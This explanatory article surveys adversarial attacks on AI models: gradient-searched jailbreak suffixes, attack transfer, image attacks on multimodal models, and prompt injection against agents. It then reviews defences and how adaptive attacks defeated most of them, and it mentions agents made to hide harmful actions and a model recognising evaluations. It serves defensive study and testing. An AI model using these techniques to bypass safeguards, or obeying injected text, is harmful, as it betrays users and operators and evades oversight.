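In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that models use predictive patterns that people don't notice. They call a pattern, or feature, useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes small changes to the input. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, robust or not. An attacker can then alter a faint texture that the model associates with dogs without changing the ears and tail that a person looks at.

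To test this, the team took small photographs in ten classes and altered each one so that a standard classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled the photograph with that class. To a person, the photographs looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as ships, for example. A new classifier trained only on these photographs still correctly classified 63.3 per cent of normal test photographs, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The invisible changes must therefore have contained real information about the classes. In a harder version, every photograph of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible content was consistently misleading, and the new classifier still scored 43.7 per cent.

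This is strong evidence that such features exist, but they don't account for every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these features from "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular trained model. Bugs are fragile, and when the team randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured images that relied mainly on them, the model returned to the correct label about 86 per cent of the time, whereas images from an ordinary attack kept their wrong label about 95 per cent of the time. The experiments used small image classifiers, so the balance between bugs and features may differ in a foundation model.

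A third explanation is that networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.0 to the evidence for a dog. Natural images rarely activate so many of these features together, so the overlap normally does little harm.

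Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy models to represent 100 features with only 20 units, so that the features overlapped (superposition). More overlap generally made the models more vulnerable, and training them to resist attacks reduced the overlap. In a full-sized image network, they could test only the effect of that training and had to estimate the overlap indirectly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, conclude from similar experiments that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary.

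Gorton and Lewis say that researchers have not agreed on the basic mechanism behind adversarial failures, and several causes may well operate together. A defender mainly needs to know whether a weakness comes from the data or from one model's weights. If it comes from the data, another company's model probably shares it, so using that model as a check gives less protection than it seems to.

### Searching for adversarial text

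Text consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't change a word very slightly, as they can when brightening a pixel by 1 per cent. The gradient describes only the effect of very small steps, and replacing one token with another is a large step. Trying every combination is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill 20 positions.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested the best automated text attacks of the time. By changing up to 30 tokens, one attack made GPT-2, an old model without safety training, produce abusive text in up to 84 per cent of cases. The same attack succeeded in at most 8 per cent of cases against Vicuna, an open chat model with safety training. But the attacks also failed in test cases where the team knew that a successful input existed. The low success rate therefore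 reflected weak attacks and was not evidence that Vicuna was safe.

A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented a better search. It adds a string of tokens to a request and uses the gradient only to suggest promising replacements for each token. It then runs the model on a sample of these suggestions, keeps the one that works best, and repeats. On Vicuna, the search produced 99 of 100 harmful behaviours in a test set.

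The attacker searches for input text that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request. To do this, the attacker chooses an opening for the answer and changes the input to reduce the model's loss on that opening, keeping the weights fixed. A distiller uses the same loss to train a student model, but changes the weights while the text stays fixed.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

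An attacker who can reach a model only through an API can't calculate its gradients, but can prepare an attack on an open model and try it on the closed one. Zou and colleagues optimised their strings on several open models at once to make them depend less on the quirks of any one model. They report success rates of up to 84 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66 per cent on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1 per cent on Claude. One possible reason for the difference is that Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers and may have picked up some of the same weaknesses. These figures are out of date. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that newer commercial models resist transferred text attacks better, partly because of separate filters on their output.

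Each of the three explanations above offers a reason why attacks transfer between models. On the linear view, models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change that misleads one tends to mislead the others. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a neural network and a much simpler classifier both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to features that models share, and found that attacks transferred most often to the network designs that learned best from the wrongly labelled photographs. In synthetic tests by Stevinson and colleagues, transfer rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the models' arrangements of overlapping features became more alike.

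Transfer also depends on where the attacker makes the change. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently. Network A turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) and multiplies it by weights w. Network B uses Q⁻¹φ(x) and Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q cancels out when the two are multiplied, just as the unknown matrix G did when researchers recovered a language model's last layer.

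Because the outputs always match, any change to x harms both networks equally. But if the attacker adds a vector δ to the internal representation, A's output shifts by w · δ and B's by w · (Qδ), which is usually different. If Q is a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions and δ is the most damaging change for A, the effect on B is on average about 1 per cent as large and is as likely to help B as to harm it.

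Experiments on language models were consistent with this. Gupta and colleagues optimised strings of numbers that they fed directly into a model in place of tokens. The strings could jailbreak the model they were made for but mostly failed on others with the same hidden size. Real models differ by more than a rotation, so the calculation is only an illustration. But it helps explain why attacks written in ordinary text, which every model receives in the same form, transfer better than attacks that change one model's internal numbers.

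### Images and sound reopen the easier route

A language model that accepts images or audio lets attackers make small, continuous changes to its input, which they cannot do with text. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each of which an attacker can alter slightly. Attackers can do the same to a recording, which speech software commonly stores as 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used altered images to make open multimodal models write abusive text, at a time when text attacks on comparable models mostly failed.

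Attacks through images can also transfer to commercial models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses several open image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for a language model. The attack makes small changes to a source picture until the encoders represent it much like a different target picture, both as a whole and in its details. It also varies brightness and colour during this process so that the result does not depend on one encoder's quirks. In the paper's examples, the altered pictures still look much like the source, but commercial models describe them in terms of the target.

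Newer models were not consistently safer. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), a similar attack succeeded in 69.2 per cent of cases on Claude 4.6 and 76.5 per cent on Claude 4.7. Such rates depend on how closely a description must match the target to count as a success. In one example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), three commercial chatbots clearly failed, describing an altered panda as a dog. In another, the descriptions of an altered bird only shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) states that its success rates hold for the models and settings tested and don't show that every model is equally vulnerable.

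A wrong description of an image can do damage even if the model breaks none of its rules. An automated moderator could approve a banned picture, or a shopping agent could buy the wrong product. Image jailbreaks, which have to make the model do something it should refuse, seem harder to transfer between models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a large study that found no image able to jailbreak a broad range of models.

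The difference between making a model misidentify a picture and jailbreaking it may explain these results. Many encoders represent dogs in similar ways, so a picture that several of them represent as a dog will probably look similar to a dog in another encoder's representation too. An image jailbreak, however, has to influence a particular language model through the component that connects it to the encoder. Gupta and colleagues compare such an image to a change in the language model's internal numbers, and they found that image jailbreaks did transfer between models that represented images in similar enough ways. A developer that builds on a widely used open encoder should therefore not rely on the fact that image jailbreaks failed to transfer in 2024.

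### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user and the eventual victim may be someone outside the conversation, whereas prompt injection is a third party's attack on the user or operator. Carlini and colleagues point out that a jailbreaker doesn't need stealth. He can send a string of nonsense, but someone planting text in an email may have to keep it from looking odd to the recipient.

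| Case | Attacker | Victim | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets a chatbot to write malware | User | Whoever the malware hits | Jailbreak |
| Hidden text in a CV tells a recruiter's assistant to recommend the applicant | Applicant | Recruiter | Prompt injection |
| A web page makes a coding assistant add malicious code to a user's program | Author of the page | User | Prompt injection that also has to overcome a refusal |
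| A customer tells an airline's chatbot, falsely, that a manager has approved a refund | User | Airline | Borderline |

The airline case fits neither definition well. The customer hasn't jailbroken the model, because the developer didn't train it to refuse refunds, which are a normal part of customer service. He also hasn't hidden anything in a document. Some security writers call this direct prompt injection because the customer's message competes with the airline's instructions. If he uploaded a booking confirmation containing the same false statement, the case would look more like ordinary prompt injection.

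The label makes little difference to the airline, which needs its refund system to check for a real approval either way. Knowing who the attacker and victim are is more useful, because it shows that training the model to refuse dangerous requests wouldn't help. Wang and Luan define a jailbreak as an input that bypasses safety mechanisms, without specifying who sends it, so their definition could also cover the malicious web page in the coding case. A team that counts incidents should record the attacker and the victim separately from the technique.

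### Why safety training leaves room for jailbreaks

A model sees many languages, formats and styles in pretraining, but its developer can train it to refuse only a limited sample of harmful requests. The model may refuse a dangerous question in plain English but answer it in a less common language or inside a story. In early jailbreaks of ChatGPT, users claimed to be safety researchers who needed examples of what a model should not say. The optimised strings of Zou and colleagues are an extreme case because hardly any normal training text looks like them.

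Training on more examples of refusals reduces this gap but can't close it, because attackers can choose inputs the developer didn't think of. Training a model to refuse anything unfamiliar would block many honest users, such as a doctor who mixes two languages when asking about an overdose.

Safety training can also act mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99 per cent of the time and with agreement 1 per cent of the time. The gap between their logits is ln 99, or about 4.6. An attacker who closes this gap makes agreement as likely as refusal, and doesn't have to influence each later token separately, because a model that has begun a helpful reply will most likely continue it.

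Carlini and colleagues found that models from 2023 that began with harmful output kept producing it without further help from the attacker. Zou and colleagues observed the same effect and described it as switching the model into a kind of "mode". They also found that targeting only the word "sure" worked poorly, because the model might agree and then answer a different question, so they targeted openings that also restated the request.

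Developers can train models to stop partway through a harmful answer. A model that writes a reasoning trace also has more opportunity to detect a problem before it replies, though the attacker's input influences the trace too. Both measures reduce how much the opening of an answer determines the rest, but they still depend on the model identifying the request as harmful.

### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

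Prompt injection works because the model receives the system prompt, the user's question and the text of any web page as one sequence of tokens. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give some parts more authority. But the markers are also tokens, and no part of the model enforces the boundaries they mark, so the training only makes the model more likely to follow the right instructions.

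In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained prompt injection by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly built website pastes a visitor's text directly into a SQL command. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end that command early and add another, perhaps to read other customers' records.

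Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database parses the command before it handles the text, so nothing the visitor types can become a command. The NCSC warns that current language models have no equivalent mechanism, and that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. It suggests thinking of the model as an inherently confusable deputy. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do something they have no authority to do themselves.

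Chu reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents, tracing every surveyed attack on their tools to a single cause called "principal trust inversion". This means that the agent obeys a stranger's text as if its user had written it. Chu was the only person to classify the papers, so another reader might have found more than one cause.

Prompt injection is also harder to prevent than SQL injection because a useful assistant sometimes has to follow instructions in the material it reads. Suppose a user tells an assistant to handle all emails from her accountant. One email asks for the March invoices, which the assistant should send. Another, from someone who has broken into the accountant's mailbox, asks for the user's bank password. Both requests arrive as data from the same address. A strict barrier between instructions and data would block the theft but also stop the assistant from sending the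 invoices.

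## Choose and test defences against adversarial inputs

An email assistant has to act on some of the requests it reads and ignore others, and no known defence separates them perfectly. Defenders can train the model to resist adversarial inputs, screen its inputs and outputs, or limit what it can do if an attack succeeds. Each approach uses more computing, reduces accuracy or makes the system less convenient, and several work mainly against jailbreaks or mainly against prompt injection. Published success rates are a poor guide to choosing a defence, because many come from tests in which the attacker did not try to get round it.

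### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks a model while it is still learning and teaches it the right answer to each attack. For an image classifier with weights θ and error J, the objective is

min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the training images x and their labels y, and Δ is the set of changes the developer expects an attacker to make, such as altering each pixel by at most ε. The inner maximisation finds the change δ that most increases the current model's error. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the software approximates the solution by taking repeated small gradient steps. With seven steps per image, training takes about eight times as much computing as ordinary training. The model also usually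 loses some accuracy on unaltered images.

The protection covers only attacks like those in Δ. A classifier that withstands faint changes in brightness may still fail on a rotated picture. The attacks used in training also have to be updated as the model learns. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out that image classifiers trained on a fixed set of old attacks soon failed against new ones, and they found the same weakness in language models.

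For a language model, nobody can define a satisfactory Δ, because a jailbreak can be almost any text. A developer can instead have another model play the attacker. OpenAI built one called GPT-Red, which sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI used it in training GPT-5.6 Sol and reports a sixfold drop in failures on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker. GPT-Red took as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which few other developers could afford.

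According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's Sol model failed on about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks but on 3.77 per cent of attacks hidden in emails, web pages and other material. OpenAI trained Sol to resist GPT-Red, so the lower figure is weak evidence of how well Sol resists attackers that use other methods.

### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

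Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee about a classifier's answer. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the class that comes up most often. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class comes up with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then no change to the input smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The guarantee works because the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap heavily, so a class that wins clearly for one also wins for the other.

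With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. In the earlier example, an attacker made the classifier label a cat as a dog by changing 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each. The size of that change is √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1.0, which is larger than R, so the certificate wouldn't cover it even though nobody could see it. More noise gives a larger R, but it also obscures the picture and makes the classifier less accurate.

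Within R, the certificate holds against every method of attack, including those nobody has invented yet. It doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, because a smoothed classifier can be consistently wrong. It also doesn't cover a rotation or a new background, which may look minor but changes many pixels a lot. There is also a small chance that the certificate is wrong, because the defender has to estimate p from samples. Establishing p ≥ 0.99 with 99.9 per cent confidence takes about 690 noisy runs that all give the same class. That many runs may be acceptable for a small image classifier, but hardly for a large model with millions of users.

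A defender can smooth a text classifier by randomly deleting or replacing tokens in its input, and certify that changing a few tokens won't alter its output. This helps against short strings of nonsense added to a request. But a jailbreaker can rephrase the whole request, and an injected instruction can be a long, fluent paragraph, so both attacks can easily change more tokens than the certificate covers.

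### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to give some parts of its input more authority than others. Typically, the developer's rules come first, followed by the operator's system prompt and then the user's request. Text from documents and tools comes last, and the model should treat it only as information. Training includes examples in which these levels conflict, such as a web page that contradicts the user, and the model learns to follow the higher level.

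This mainly addresses prompt injection, though it also helps when a user tries to overrule the operator. It does less against jailbreaks, where the difficulty is usually recognising a disguised request rather than deciding whose instructions count. Such training can also fail. Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions apart from data, and succeeded in every case, typically by imitating a system message. Applying the ranking strictly could also block the accountant's honest request for the March invoices.

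### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A developer can leave the model unchanged and use separate classifiers to check its inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built such a system against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and language models generated training examples from it. The output classifier scores an answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

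Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by classifiers, with rewards of up to $15,000. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answered at even half the detail of an unguarded model. In automated tests, a later, more practical version refused over 95 per cent of jailbreaks that it hadn't seen in training, compared with 14 per cent without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7 per cent.

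The two sets of results come from different versions. The prototype that people spent 3,000 hours attacking refused far more harmless requests than the cheaper version, so those attacks don't show how well the cheaper version would resist skilled attackers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that later attackers found. Some split a forbidden request into pieces that looked harmless. Others got the model to answer in a code that the output classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the request. These methods can make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under another.

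Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. To save computing, the final system first applies a linear probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the model has already calculated internally. Only the 5.5 per cent of traffic that the probe flags as suspicious goes to a larger classifier. In the table, an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

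| System | Computing cost compared with earlier design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and convincing, but the last gain in robustness is less certain. At the rate measured for the two-stage system, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48 per cent chance of finding one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. But nobody in the reward programme found one for the two-stage system either, and outside experts later found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

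### Designs that limit what a deceived model can do

A team can also assume that someone will eventually deceive the model, and limit the damage this can do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this by separating planning from reading untrusted documents. Suppose a user asks her assistant to send the March invoices to her accountant. One model, which receives only her request, writes a short program that finds the invoices, looks up the accountant's address and sends the email. If the program needs something from an untrusted document, such as an invoice number, a second model that can't use any tools extracts it.

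The software that runs the program records where each value came from. Before each action, it checks a policy, for example that invoices may go only to addresses in the user's contacts. A hidden instruction to forward the invoices to a stranger can't add a step, because the model that wrote the program never read the instruction. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) therefore describes CaMeL's guarantees as deterministic, unlike those of classifiers, which only make an attack less likely to succeed.

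CaMeL's guarantee covers the program's actions, but not the truth of the data it uses. An attacker can still supply a false invoice number or distort a summary. Someone also has to write the policies, and a carelessly written policy lets attacks through. If the user tells the assistant to do whatever her accountant asks by email, the first model can't plan the work without reading the emails. The assistant then has to check with her, refuse, or give up some of the protection.

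A simpler rule limits combinations of access. An agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally has what practitioners call the "lethal trifecta", which lets a stranger steal data. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that an agent in higher-risk uses should never have all three at once. This prevents theft but not every kind of harm. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a planted email makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user misses the deadline, although no data has left her mailbox.

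Operators can also require a person to approve irreversible actions. This works only if people read what they approve. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people who click through every request provide an illusion of oversight.

| Defence | Against jailbreaks | Against prompt injection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Helps with attacks like those in training | Same | Heavy computing; some loss of accuracy |
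| Randomised smoothing | Certifies only small changes | Same | Hundreds of runs per input |
| Ranking instructions | Helps little | Makes success less likely | May ignore honest requests in documents |
| Input and output classifiers | Make success less likely | Help less, because injected text can look harmless | False refusals; computing |
| CaMeL and access limits | Don't stop forbidden answers | Limit harmful actions, but not false content | Less flexible assistants; policies to write |
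| Human approval | Doesn't stop forbidden answers | Stops actions that people examine | Delay and fatigue |

### Twelve defences that failed a harder test

Nasr and colleagues retested twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. Many of the original tests used a fixed list of old attacks or a general search method not tailored to the defence. The new attacks adapted to each defence. In one method, a language model proposed variations, software scored the results, and the best became the starting point for the next round. In another, the attacking model learned from its successes through reinforcement learning. The team also used gradient-based searches and human testers.

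| Defence | How it works | Target | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark trusted text or repeat the user's request | Prompt injection | Above 95% success |
| RPO | Adds an optimised defensive prompt | Jailbreaks | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate data from instructions | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
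| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injection attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify inputs | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies inputs | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether an input distracts a model from a secret task | Prompt injection | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | Prompt injection | 76%; 95% when the attacker knew the defence |

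Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1 per cent of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2 per cent. The detectors often failed because the injected text looked like an ordinary office instruction. A stricter detector would have caught more of this text but also blocked more legitimate messages.

The high percentages are success rates for a determined attacker after a long search, so a casual attacker wouldn't necessarily succeed nine times in ten. Nasr and colleagues allowed the attacks a large amount of computing to test whether the defences worked at all. They still see some use for detectors against unsophisticated attacks. The twelve defences they tested didn't include CaMeL or Anthropic's classifiers, so the results don't show how well those would have worked.

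### Setting up a fair test

A company testing whether its email assistant can leak customer records should define a leak precisely enough for testers to count, for example as the assistant sending any record to an address outside the company. "Unsafe behaviour" is too vague, because two testers could disagree about whether the same reply is unsafe.

The company then has to decide what the attacker can see and change, from text alone to the full weights. For an agent, the test should also specify which emails or files the attacker controls. It's safest to assume that the attacker knows the defence, since knowing it raised the attack success rate against MELON from 76 to 95 per cent. The attacker's budget can be a number of attempts, hours of work or a sum of money, but it should be the same for every defence the company compares.

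Where possible, ordinary software should judge whether an attack succeeded. In most scenarios of the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, software checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's reply, for example on whether it hid the attack from the user. Attackers can fool a model used as a judge, so Nasr and colleagues also verified every successful attack by hand.

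The test should cover the complete product. During Anthropic's first trial, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had raised an alarm. The classifier had worked, but a real attacker would have received the text anyway.

Testers should include people as well as automated search, and both should use the results of failed attempts to revise their attacks. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans because more than 500 people took part and only one of them had to succeed each time, but real attackers have the same advantage.

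The report should give the success rate per attempt and the share of targets that fail after many attempts. It should also give the share of honest requests that the same configuration refuses, because a filter that blocks everything would stop every attack. Even low refusal rates matter for a large service. At ten million requests a day, a rate of 0.05 per cent means 5,000 refusals, and 0.38 per cent means 38,000. Some of these refusals will be justified, so someone has to examine a sample.

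### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A defence that stops 99 per cent of attempts would probably fail at least once against someone who tries 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

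Real attempts are not independent, as results for Claude Opus 4.5 show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark of strong attacks by Gray Swan, a security company:

| Attempts | Calculated from 1% | Calculated from 4.7% | Measured for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 38% | 33.6% |
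| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The two figures of 63 per cent match only by coincidence. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, a hundred attempts would almost always include a success. The measured rate therefore rose much more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some targets are much harder than others. In an extreme case, if an attack always worked on 1 per cent of targets and never on the rest, its success rate would be 1 per cent after one attempt and still 1 per cent after a hundred.

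Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successes against several models rose more steeply for a time, perhaps because participants had found a method they could reuse. Testers should therefore measure success after 10 and 100 attempts rather than extrapolate from the first.

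A low success rate per attempt also reflects how hard it is to find an attack, and can understate the danger once somebody has found one. When the team repeated successful attacks on the same model, Claude and GPT models failed again at least half the time. With prompt injection, repeating an attack may take no extra effort, because the attacker can put the instruction on one web page and wait for thousands of agents to read it.

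### Results from public competitions

The largest public test of agents ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to The Decoder, nearly 2,000 people took part, and every agent broke its own rules at least once. Zou, Lin and colleagues report 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 scenarios, of which more than 60,000 (about 3.3 per cent) succeeded. The successes included unauthorised access to data and illicit financial transactions. Andy Zou said in a talk on the competition, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, that 15 to 50 per cent of attacks also worked on other models.

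Dziemian and colleagues report on a second competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded in 8,648 of them (3.2 per cent). The overall rate is close to that of 2025, but most attacks now had to make the agent both do something harmful and hide it from the user. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5 per cent of attempts) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5 per cent). Participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them.

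Attacks that defeated the strongest model were the most likely to work on others. Those that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, whereas none of the attacks that worked on the weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A company that tests only with attacks on open models that are easy to defeat may therefore greatly overestimate its protection.

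These rates are higher than most companies should expect, because participants could read the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. But they had only one turn to influence the agent, so the test missed attacks that build up over several turns. The results also depended on a few skilled people. Four of the five families of widely reusable attacks each came from a single participant.

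### Developers' own figures for 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, or safety report, for the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, mentions "regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the two models refuse. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the card, describes the problem as partly mitigated but gives no figures for the drop or the correction.

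A newer model can therefore be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces, and customers should repeat their own tests before switching. They should also measure false refusals again, because a model that refuses more high-risk requests may turn away more legitimate researchers. OpenAI checks that jailbreaks from earlier tests no longer work and also runs new automated attacks. The old attacks alone would show only that it had fixed known weaknesses. According to the GPT-6.2 card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated, and a model that recognises a test might behave more cautiously than it would with a real attacker.

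The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) relays Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The table lists them alongside other results for the same or older models.

| Model | Test of prompt injection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by GPT-Red | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests with hidden instructions | 3.77% |
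| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | All attempts in the public competition | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Attacks that had already worked on some model | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One "very strong" attack | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, no added safeguards | 3.70% |
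| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, with safeguards | None in 129 scenarios |

Failure rates from different tests are not directly comparable, because the tests differ in the strength of the attacks, the number of attempts, the tools the agent could use and the safeguards around it. OpenAI's figure for Sol is 0.05 per cent and Anthropic's for Opus 5 is 2.0 per cent, yet Sol failed ten times as often on the benchmark used for both models. Even a test with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent in similar scenarios.

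Developers also differ in what they publish. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of use, including coding and browsing. OpenAI reported one, which used known attacks on connections to other services, and Google published none. A buyer can't infer from a missing figure whether the result was good or bad.

Independent tests are easier to compare because every model faces the same attacks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release by a non-profit security organisation, describes testing 1,500 combinations of publicly known jailbreak techniques on each of four models. The tests found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, the first at a cost of about $58, and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first at about $278. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after about $14,200 of spending. Finding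 one by this method would cost at least that much, though an expert with a new idea might need less.

Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026 covering prompt injection and other risks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time. Google did well here and poorly in FAR.AI's test, but the two results concern different models and different kinds of attack, so they don't conflict.

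### Contain prompt injection or train it away?

The argument for training is that attacks now succeed much less often. When Dziemian and colleagues ran the same set of successful attacks on two generations of Google's models, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. Part of this drop may come from the test, since participants had developed attacks against the older model but not the newer one. Even so, in later tests with different attacks, the success rate against the best models was about 2 per cent after 15 attempts. Training also keeps assistants flexible, because a model that can judge an email sensibly doesn't need a policy for every case.

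The case for containment is that a low attack success rate in testing doesn't show that other attacks will fail. Nasr and colleagues raised success rates from near zero to above 90 per cent by changing the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues conclude from the reusable attacks that training alone isn't enough, and call for designs that keep untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never eliminate prompt injection.

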